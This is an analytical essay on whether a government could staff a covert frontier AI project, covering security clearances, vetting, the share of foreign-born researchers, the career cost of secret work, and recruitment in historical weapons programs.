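A government that found enough qualified researchers would still turn some of them away for fear of spies. Citizenship rules exclude everyone without an accepted nationality. Individual vetting judges each person on their debts, travel, relatives and past conduct. Informal exclusion happens when officials or managers avoid people because of their ethnicity, their politics or a parent living abroad, whatever the written rules allow, so even a citizen with a spotless record may never get an offer.

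### How an American clearance works

The basic rules for US security clearances come from *Executive Order 12968* (1995). Only US citizens can hold a clearance, and an agency must show that the job requires access to classified information. Investigators look into the candidate's background, and adjudicators then decide whether the record shows loyalty, honesty and freedom from outside pressure. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so a candidate can fail without having done anything wrong.

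The order forbids discrimination by race or national origin, but *Foreign Influence*, the official guideline on foreign ties, lets adjudicators consider which country an applicant's relatives live in and whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Decisions depend a lot on the individual case. In *ISCR Case No. 02-08127*, Leonard (2003), a Defense Department administrative judge, granted a clearance to someone with family in Vietnam. Coacher (2022), another such judge, denied one to an applicant who had not resolved concerns about foreign influence.

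A foreigner can get only a Limited Access Authorization. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most US background checks, says in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that this authorization goes no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret. It covers a single project and ends when the project does. Under the executive order, investigators must be able to check the person's last ten years, and the person may see only what the United States could release to their own government. For a Chinese citizen, that last condition would rule out practically everything in a secret AI project unless the head of the agency made an exception.

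### How long vetting takes

Clearances for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret access, took an average of 148 days in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That was down from 220 days two quarters earlier but still above the target of 75. Moderate-risk posts took 85 days, and their target is 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

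Contractors' average wait is longer when all cases are included. The trade site ClearanceJobs reports an official average of 243 days for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance, with 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. All such figures are approximate, since Congress's audit office, the GAO, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

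The clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official averages don't yet show a reduction that large, and faster checks wouldn't by themselves shorten the 126 days that contractors wait for a decision.

About 80 percent of people in vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). For high-risk posts, the preliminary decision took 24 days on average in the spring of 2026. Being allowed to start work doesn't include access to secrets, but the executive order permits temporary access in exceptional circumstances. A government determined to hire a few dozen researchers could probably have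 them working within weeks.

Vetting might also draw attention to a covert project, because investigators sometimes interview a candidate's friends and family. In the United States these interviews would reveal little, because so many people are vetted that an interview could concern almost any kind of government work. About 984,000 contractors alone are under continuous vetting, the automated record checks that follow a clearance.

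### How many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad

Published estimates rely on birthplaces and first degrees rather than citizenship. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covered leading researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. By 2022 the Chinese share had reached 38 percent, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2025 imply that only about a third of the conference's US-based authors were trained in the United States.

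Official statistics on a broader group are similar. In 2023, 57 percent of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists in the United States were foreign-born, according to National Science Board data cited in Agarwal's *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*. The share can be higher in elite teams. All 11 researchers Meta first named to its superintelligence laboratory were immigrants, seven of them from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

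A citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than these numbers suggest, because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts people as foreign-born even after they become Americans. Agarwal adds that the vast majority of foreign-born science and engineering workers are either naturalized or permanent residents, though permanent residents can't hold clearances. Many foreign-born researchers evidently qualify for at least some defense jobs, since they make up more than half of the STEM doctorate holders in defense-related industries, according to an Institute for Progress report cited by the AAU, an association of research universities.

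The rule mostly affects young researchers. Temporary visa holders earned more than half of American doctorates in fields such as computer science in 2024, according to NCSES, and 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad, according to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. An American covert project would therefore have to give up many early-career recruits, who would be the easiest to hide because they have published the least.

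### What advocates of a government project propose

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the fullest public treatment of this problem. Harris and Harris, who run the AI security advisory company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told them that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high portion of its staff were Chinese nationals.

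Harris and Harris worry about coercion. Former intelligence officials told them that Chinese state security puts pressure on ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, through relatives and property in China. The pressure may start with restrictions on a relative's health care or career and go as far as imprisonment. Harris and Harris therefore want detailed inquiries into family and travel, constant monitoring of communications, and a requirement that staff hand over their phones for inspection. They concede that this would slow research and annoy researchers.

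They also think the project needs foreigners. They recommend a quicker clearance process that uses more commercial and public data, and an aggressive expansion of Limited Access Authorizations. But issuing more of these would do little for the people they most want to keep, because the authorizations go no higher than Secret and cover only information the holder's own government may see. Congress or the president would have to change what the authorization permits.

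Much of their evidence is anonymous, as is normal for the subject, so it is hard to judge how often such coercion succeeds. If security officers treat ethnicity as a warning sign, they come close to the discrimination that the executive order forbids. A few months before the report appeared, ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) accepted that Chinese espionage was a real threat but warned against wrongfully persecuting Chinese scientists in response.

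A more practical objection is that most staff don't need such strict vetting. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work at the laboratories doesn't require direct access to a model's full parameters. Only small groups would have to follow the tightest rules. Harris and Harris reply, in effect, that experts can pass on a valuable algorithm in a ten-minute conversation.

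Nevo's answer works reasonably well for a classified project whose main aim is to prevent theft. It works much less well for a covert project, because a researcher who never works with the parameters may still know the project exists.

### Refugees and the British bomb

Britain tried to keep foreigners out of its most important secret research at the start of the Second World War. Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, were physicists at the University of Birmingham, where their colleagues were developing radar. The authorities kept them off the radar work because Peierls became a British citizen only in early 1940 and Frisch was still officially an enemy alien. They remained free to think about nuclear fission because it seemed unlikely to matter in the war.

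In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a short memorandum on how to make a bomb from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. They calculated that about a pound of pure uranium-235 might be enough, while other physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. The true figure is many times larger than a pound, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon. Their memorandum led to the official British study that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The committee in charge at first refused to tell the two men what it was doing with their idea, but later brought them in.

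The citizenship rule that kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls out of radar work didn't waste their talent, but only because officials had misjudged which project mattered. Had officials understood what fission could do, they would presumably have excluded the two men from that work too. The fission project's openness to foreigners also let Peierls later recruit another German refugee, Klaus Fuchs, who gave the bomb's secrets to Moscow.

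### South Africa's native-born bomb builders

South Africa built six nuclear weapons between the late 1970s and 1989 under much stricter rules. The program reportedly accepted only South African-born citizens with no other nationality. Under apartheid it also drew its specialists almost entirely from the white minority, about 4.5 million people, so informal exclusion by race shrank the pool of candidates far more than the birthplace rule did.

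The program could do this because it was small. David Albright, a physicist who investigated it afterward, reported in *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994) that it employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on the weapons, and 20 built the devices. By 1989 it had about 300 people, half of them in weapons work. These totals exclude the much larger workforce that produced the enriched uranium.

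South Africa was also a follower, in the sense used earlier for AI teams. It chose the simplest kind of bomb, whose basic design had been public for decades, and some of its nuclear scientists had trained in the United States. The program could therefore draw on foreign knowledge even though its rule about birth excluded foreigners. A government that wanted only to match last year's AI could copy this approach fairly easily, but leading the field would take more researchers, and more unusual ones, than such a narrow pool might supply.

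### From the pool to the team

A rough calculation shows how much the filters could matter for AI. It starts with the NeurIPS authors in each country, about 8,700 in the United States and 10,500 in China, and assumes as before that one in ten could do frontier work. Each percentage below applies to the people left after the previous row.

| | US, low | US, high | China, low | China, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
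| Qualified researchers | 870 | 870 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Eligible by citizenship | 35% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Likely to pass vetting | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Willing to join | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Researchers available** | **15** | **274** | **47** | **463** |

The low estimate of the American citizenship share counts only researchers trained in the United States, and the high estimate assumes that about half of the rest have naturalized. The Chinese estimates are based on how few researchers in China took their first degree abroad. The vetting rates are guesses, though a Chinese project that rejected everyone with foreign experience would lose nearly half of a team like DeepSeek's.

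Researchers' willingness to join is the least certain of all. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to accept the inconvenience because those researchers regard building superintelligence as a calling. A project that broke an international agreement would put off some people who would happily join a legal one, and neither prediction was about such a project.

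Even so, unwillingness to join removes the largest share of candidates in every column. Raising the share who are willing from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the final number of candidates by five in either country, while going from strict to lenient vetting less than doubles it. Citizenship matters a good deal in the United States, where the high value is twice the low one, but hardly at all in China.

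A follower team needs 43 researchers and a leading team needs 215. In the low case, the United States could staff neither, and China could barely staff a follower team. In the high case, both countries could staff a leading team, but the American project would have to hire more than three-quarters of the available researchers. If the United States dropped its citizenship rule, the number of researchers available to it in the low case would rise from 15 to about 44, just enough for a follower team. Foreigners would probably fail vetting more often than citizens, which would lower that figure.

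China has 1.7 to 3.1 times as many available researchers as the United States, although its initial pool is only 1.2 times as large. Citizenship accounts for nearly all of the difference that the larger initial pool doesn't explain. But headcounts understate the talent China would lose if strict vetting excluded researchers with American ties. Johnston and Zegart report in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that the 80 DeepSeek contributors who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most accomplished group in the company's pool, with an average of 4,108 citations.

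### The cost of suspicion

People a government distrusts can also take their skills to a rival. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. US authorities withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile development.

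People can come under suspicion without ever applying for a clearance. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the government had racially profiled them. A company's political statements can have a similar effect. One Chinese researcher left Anthropic partly because of its public statements about China, according to a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025).

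Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025, despite several years of visa trouble and espionage cases. This is good evidence that resentment alone drives few of them out of the country, but much weaker evidence of whether they would join a secret government project. A covert project also has to worry about anyone it approaches and offends.

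### Whether nationality predicts betrayal

The case for exclusion has some statistical support. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born. Immigrants made up roughly 12 percent of the population over those years, so they appeared in the count at about ten times the rate of other residents.

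That ratio doesn't apply directly to a vetted AI team. The count includes commercial espionage and people sent by foreign governments, whereas a project would be choosing among researchers with long public careers. Investigators may also find more spies in the communities they watch most closely. They also make mistakes in those communities. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the prominent cases against Chinese researchers collapsed.

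Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department, covers only American spies. About a third of those who began spying after 1990 were naturalized citizens, and divided loyalties had become a more common motive. The sample contained only a few dozen people, but foreign ties seem to raise the risk. However, a rule based on birthplace would have missed most of these spies, who were native-born.

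How much the extra risk matters depends on how much vetting can reduce it. Suppose that each native-born member of a leading team has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the project in a year. With 215 such researchers, the risk in the first year is about 2 percent. If half of them were foreign-born and ten times as likely to reveal it, the risk would be about 11 percent. If vetting made the foreign-born researchers only twice as likely to reveal it, the risk would be about 3 percent, a small increase in exchange for twice as many researchers. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody has published good evidence on how much vetting reduces the difference.

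## What secret work costs a scientist's career

Researchers who join a covert project can't publish, so they get no public credit for making a discovery first. Later employers see several empty years on their résumés and can't tell what they did. Colleagues elsewhere can't help with problems they aren't allowed to hear about. The project may restrict travel and later jobs, and if its work breaks the law or an international agreement, its staff may face prosecution or the contempt of their peers. In the previous section's estimates, researchers' willingness to join mattered more than vetting or citizenship, and these losses and risks are a large part of why they would refuse.

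### The price of not publishing

Scientists may accept lower pay in exchange for the right to publish, but comparing salaries across companies can hide this. Companies that allow publishing tend to attract better scientists, who would earn more anywhere, so these companies often pay about as well as companies that don't allow it. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) avoids this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person.

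He surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates, most of them finishing temporary research posts, who had received a total of 223 job offers. After he dropped non-research jobs and people with only one offer, 66 candidates and 166 offers remained. Permission to publish had almost no relation to salary when he compared different people, but when he compared offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. A biologist offered $60,000, roughly the average, by a firm that allowed publishing could have expected nearly $80,000 from a firm that forbade it.

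The estimate is shaky because more than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, which leaves perhaps a dozen that didn't. When Stern excluded academic jobs, the difference became smaller and only marginally significant. Scientists could also name the firms in his sample on a résumé, so his figure doesn't include the other ways covert work hurts a career.

Scientists also differ widely in how much pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports a survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to enter industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Candidates asked for more if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society,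 and for less if they cared about money. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that students who preferred industry to academia were more concerned with salary and access to resources. A secret project with plenty of chips could satisfy such people fairly well.

A secret AI project would have more trouble recruiting the best scientists. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing rules. The more capable scientists wanted more money to accept limits on publishing, because they cared more about it. A secretive employer can avoid this extra cost by hiring people who don't mind the limits, but it may end up with a weaker staff.

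A state could easily afford the average premium for secret work. Suppose each of the follower team's 43 researchers could earn $1 million a year in an open job and wanted a third more to work in secret. The extra cost would be about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research computing in 2025. But higher pay won't recruit people who refuse at any price, and a team trying to lead the field would probably want some of them.

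### Empty years on a résumé

Employers can also use papers to judge researchers they don't know. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) measured how much one paper helps. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that releases the referees' reports on every submission, including rejected ones. Among 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar backgrounds and referee ratings.

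One accepted paper raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect is large, since only about 11 percent of new computer science PhDs were joining those companies around 2020. It was strongest for students and recent graduates in temporary research posts.

The study measured the benefit of one additional paper, not the harm of publishing nothing for five years. That harm is probably greatest for young researchers, who may have no earlier work to show, whereas a senior researcher's old papers would still count for something. This is a problem for a covert project because young researchers are also the easiest to hide.

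### Who got the credit for public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely was difficult for armed forces. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company about a way to protect a call. The recipient would add noise to the line and then subtract it, but an eavesdropper couldn't remove it. Ellis realized that two people might not need a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. In 1970 he proved in an internal report that this was possible in principle.

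He said he left the practical method to others because his number theory was weak. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, found a method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product to the sender, who uses it to encrypt the message. Anyone may see the product, but reading the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then devised a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line.

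GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in California, published the same key exchange Williamson had devised in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT came up with a close variant of Cocks's method. All five later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. GCHQ released Ellis's account only in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998).

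Secrecy also confused the credit among the three men. Ellis writes that people often credited him with Williamson's key exchange because he had described it to them inside the agency. The US National Security Agency honored all three in 2021, but its *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* names Ellis as the inventor of the 1973 system. Ellis attributes that system to Cocks. Scientists outside secret work can settle such questions by looking up who published first.

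Other people may also build less on a discovery that was kept secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and the economist Daniel Gross found that these orders reduced later invention based on the work in those applications. He studied technologies rather than careers, but an inventor whose work nobody builds on is unlikely to become well known.

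GCHQ kept good mathematicians despite all this. Cocks and Williamson were still advising the agency in 2015. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks had no idea at the time how important his method would become, because hardly anyone outside government used cryptography. Giving up credit is easier when the work seems minor, and a researcher who made a breakthrough on a covert AI project would probably recognize its importance at once.

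GCHQ's mathematicians could also discuss their secret work with other cryptographers. Ellis explains that cryptographers work in closed communities large enough to maintain quality, and GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies. A covert team of 43 researchers would have no such allies, so its members would have to rely on one another to find mistakes.

### Apple's ban on publishing

Apple was known for its secrecy and for years did not let its AI researchers publish. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that the company was "completely out of the loop", as quoted by Cult of Mac. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban had hurt Apple's ability to hire top people. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at the conference now called NeurIPS that its researchers could publish. He said the reason was to attract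 and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). A first paper followed within weeks.

Apple's decision to change its policy, despite being so secretive, suggests that secrecy did hurt its hiring. These reports don't show how much, since they contain no figures on hiring before and after the change. *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic, told Business Insider that Apple's closed approach could make it harder to hire the best researchers. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook, which was competing with Apple for the same people. Cult of Mac also mentions reports that Apple's privacy policy put off some students, who wanted the kind of customer data that Apple didn't collect.

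Apple was also asking candidates in 2016 to give up publishing when they had an easy alternative. Google and Facebook paid well, had large computers and let their researchers publish.

### Why AI companies can publish less and still recruit

That alternative has since become less attractive. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive ones on generative AI, the Financial Times reported. According to figures from the data company Zeki, cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two.

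Zeki's researchers think the publishing rules may have contributed, but current and former DeepMind employees also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep much of their training methods secret, so people who left mainly because they couldn't publish would be unlikely to choose them. DeepMind still hires more people than it loses.

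For years, many researchers have made a similar trade by leaving universities for companies, where they tend to publish less and earn more. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year afterward. Their earnings rose 63 percent compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. Nobody can say how much of that increase compensated them for publishing less, since companies also offer better computers and may expect longer hours.

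Most AI researchers therefore seem willing to publish less if the pay and computing power are good. They may mind a covert job more, because it would take away the public record of their work as well as the papers. An engineer who spent three years on Google's Gemini models and published nothing can still tell a rival company about the job. The company can try Gemini, find the engineer's name in the credits and ask former colleagues about the engineer. A classified laboratory whose existence is public falls somewhere between these two cases.

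| | Leading AI company | Acknowledged classified laboratory | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Some, after internal review | Unclassified work only | None on the secret work |
| Public credit | A name in the credits, at some companies | Perhaps after declassification | None while the project stays hidden |
| What a later employer can check | Employer, role and released models | Employer and general field | Very little |
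| Colleagues to consult | People at other companies and universities | Cleared staff at other sites | Other members of the project |
| Moving to another employer | Sometimes after a delay | Possible, with a duty of secrecy | Perhaps only with the government's permission |

Even a short delay before changing jobs can upset AI researchers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that bar some departing DeepMind staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them in full. One complaint was that a year is "forever in AI". A covert project might need to keep people from talking to competitors for much longer.

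If an agreement halted frontier research, no lawful employer could offer such work. Someone who turned down the covert project would keep their public record but lose the work they were trained for, and the project might have the only computers on which they could do it. For people who care most about the research itself, joining could then do little harm to their careers, and law and conscience would matter more to their decision.

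### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He rebutted the main charges, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the explanation they heard was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later moved into medical physics and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

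Historians generally regard Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. Counting departures can understate the influence of conscience, because it leaves out people who refused to join. Lise Meitner, for example, who helped explain fission, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used. A few shared his doubts but stayed because they feared a public stand would harm their careers. Career worries can therefore help a secret project keep people it has hired. After several years of secret work, a researcher has less to show another employer and more reason to stay on good terms with the government.

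AI researchers today object more openly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several people who worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 and warned about the risks. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes spending months asking people, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics, to help preserve the company's commitment not to support autonomous weapons. Nearly all declined to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept hiring much faster than they lose people, but a covert project would be smaller, and the resignation of one of the few people able to direct its research could do real damage.

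### What a legal ban would add

Scher guesses, without a survey or model, that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher reasons that people obey laws partly because they fear punishment, that banned research would carry a stigma, and that investors would withdraw their money. The draft agreement requires governments to prevent the research but doesn't set the penalties, and Scher notes that the result would depend on whether people believed the ban would be enforced.

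The figure also covers total effort, so it isn't an estimate of how many researchers would be willing to continue. Effort would collapse if all the funding disappeared, even if every researcher wanted to continue.

A state-ordered project could escape much of this effect. The government would promise its staff immunity at home and provide the money and computers. It could also tell them that a rival was cheating too, which would make the work look like a patriotic duty. Scher suggests that world leaders declare participation a serious offense even when a superior orders it. A government that meant to cheat could make that declaration and privately exempt its own team.

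Fear of arrest abroad, or of prosecution at home after a change of government, might still deter some researchers. Others would refuse because they believed the agreement was right and the work was dangerous, and no promise of immunity would change their minds.

The table shows what share of the researchers who meet the citizenship rules and pass vetting would have to agree to join the project. It uses the previous section's figures, under both the strict and lenient assumptions.

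| | Researchers who qualify | Must agree for a follower team | Must agree for a leading team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States, strict | 152 | 28% | More than all of them |
| United States, lenient | 548 | 8% | 39% |
| China, strict | 472 | 9% | 46% |
| China, lenient | 926 | 5% | 23% |

If only 1 percent of researchers were willing to do secret work, the bottom of Scher's range, neither country could staff even a follower team. At 10 percent, China could staff a follower team under either set of assumptions and the United States only under the lenient one, but neither could staff a leading team. If a state's protection raised the figure to a third, both countries could staff a follower team in every case, but only China, under lenient assumptions, could clearly staff a leading one. About a third of the industry-bound candidates surveyed by Sauermann and Roach said they would give up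 publishing without extra pay.

A third is probably optimistic, because those candidates were considering ordinary companies and had no reason to think about prison or a broken treaty. The best scientists also valued publishing most, so a leading team could reach 215 researchers and still lack the people it most wanted.

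## Recruiting without advertising the job

A covert project can't advertise jobs, so it needs another way to reach researchers who would agree to secret work. Past weapons programs found people through four main channels. A trusted scientist personally invites someone to join, and usually has to hint at the reason. An employer transfers its own staff to a new site, and may tell them little beyond their new duties. A government assigns graduates to their first jobs. The military drafts people and posts them wherever it needs their skills. Graduates and soldiers may learn what they are working on only after they arrive, or never.

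### Oppenheimer's invitations

In early 1943 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had to find staff for the new laboratory at Los Alamos. He could show candidates a letter from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American war research. In it, they described the work as the development and manufacture of "an instrument of war" and did not mention an atomic bomb.

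Senior scientists wanted to know more than that, since most of them already had war work such as radar. In *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), a letter defending his fitness for secret work, Oppenheimer recalled that he had to tell them enough to show that the job was feasible and might affect the outcome of the war. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who also recruited for the project, revealed less, telling people that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain once they came. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, he recalled that this "almost always brought them". Such an offer works only if the candidate trusts the person making it. Robert Christy, who had studied under Oppenheimer, said he would have followed him more or less anywhere.

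An invitation could also bring in a whole team. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had been working on a way to separate uranium until the government closed its project. Wilson called the group "a research team without a problem", and its members signed up together, as Seidel recounts in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. An agreement that halted frontier AI research would also leave many teams without a project.

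Even so, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came to Los Alamos, according to Seidel. Oppenheimer remembered that most of the people he talked to had come. The two accounts may be compatible, because some of the 33 weren't free to accept. Ernest Lawrence, for instance, wouldn't release Franz Kurie from his laboratory in Berkeley. Oppenheimer may also have been counting junior scientists, who were probably easier to recruit.

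The scientists Oppenheimer most wanted could bargain over the terms of their work. Groves planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, and several leading physicists objected. Oppenheimer warned Conant that others would also reconsider joining if the army insisted. Groves agreed to start with a civilian laboratory. Robert Bacher, who came to run experimental physics, submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military, which it never did.

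### Transfers and drafted technicians

Companies supplied many of the project's managers and engineers. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, moved many of its best technical people there from other parts of its business. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, took staff from its parent company, Kodak. When other firms refused to release key people, federal officials could declare them available over the employer's protests, according to the official history of the Manhattan District, the army organization in charge.

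That power worked on employers, but the scientists could still bargain over their salaries. The Manhattan District thought many of their demands unjustified but met them because the project couldn't succeed without the scientists.

Los Alamos had recruited its senior physicists by promising them civilian status, but the enlisted technicians it also depended on heavily had no such leverage. In May 1943 the army created the Special Engineer Detachment, which put enlisted men with technical training to work on the bomb instead of sending them into combat. The army found them on college campuses, in one of its training programs and in a national register of scientists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By 1945 the detachment had over 3,000 soldiers, 1,800 of them at Los Alamos, as the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*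 reports. *Scientists in uniform* puts the share of the laboratory in uniform at 42 percent.

The army also tracked every soldier who transferred out of the project, so that no commander would send them anywhere the enemy might capture them.

### Assigned graduates in the Soviet Union and China

Soviet graduates had to work for several years, usually three, in a job that an official commission chose for them. Secret institutes could claim some of the best students, who might know their future workplace only by a post-office box number. The state could assign established scientists as well. Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that in 1946 and 1947 he turned down two offers to leave pure physics. In 1948 the government put him in a group working on the hydrogen bomb without asking him, and he became one of the bomb's main designers. Compulsion didn't hurt his work, because he came to think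 the weapon necessary and found the physics absorbing.

A few famous people could still refuse, though they faced consequences. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's leading physicists, asked to leave the bomb project in 1945. Stalin let him go, but Kapitsa lost his institute the next year. The state also used the skills of scientists it had imprisoned.

China relied even more on the young. In 1958 officials chose Deng Jiaxian, a 34-year-old physicist with an American doctorate, to lead the design of its first atomic bomb. At first his team consisted of recent graduates with an average age of 23, and more experienced scientists joined later, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s ‘father of 2 bombs’ only emerged from the shadows* (2024). Deng couldn't tell his family what he would be doing or where. He could not visit his seriously ill mother while working on the bomb,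 and he reached her deathbed only after the test in October 1964. The government made his name public a month before he died in 1986.

Others disappeared in the same way. Wang Ganchang had led the discovery of a new particle at an international institute near Moscow in 1959. He left in December 1960 and returned to China to work on the bomb, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders*. Yu Min, who led the design of the hydrogen bomb, remained anonymous for more than 30 years, according to Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019). Many ordinary workers did not know what they were building. Wang Suide, a former soldier, told reporters that he and his colleagues learned they had been building an atomic bomb when they saw news of the test, according to China Daily's *Nuclear testing so secret workers didn't know* (2014).

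Outsiders are less likely to notice when new graduates disappear from view than when someone like Wang Ganchang does, and Deng's team shows that graduates can do difficult work under a few experienced leaders. However, China was following other countries, as South Africa did later, so its success is only weak evidence that this approach would work for a project trying to lead.

### What drew people, in war and in peace

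Pay mattered most to recruits who knew nothing about the project's purpose. Bill Wilcox asked at his interview what he would work on at Oak Ridge and was told only that it was secret. Phil Gardner, who recruited for Hanford across seven states, didn't know the purpose himself. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner's Interview*, he recalls offering laborers about a dollar an hour in parts of Arkansas where they probably earned 25 to 35 cents. In eleven months he and his colleagues sent more than 15,000 people to Hanford from four states whose officials had told him nobody was available.

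Housing attracted some people and put off others. A bed at Oak Ridge cost one janitor $1.50 a week, but most Hanford workers had to leave their families behind and live in barracks. In the Soviet Union, where several families often shared one apartment, a private home could be a strong reason to accept a secret post.

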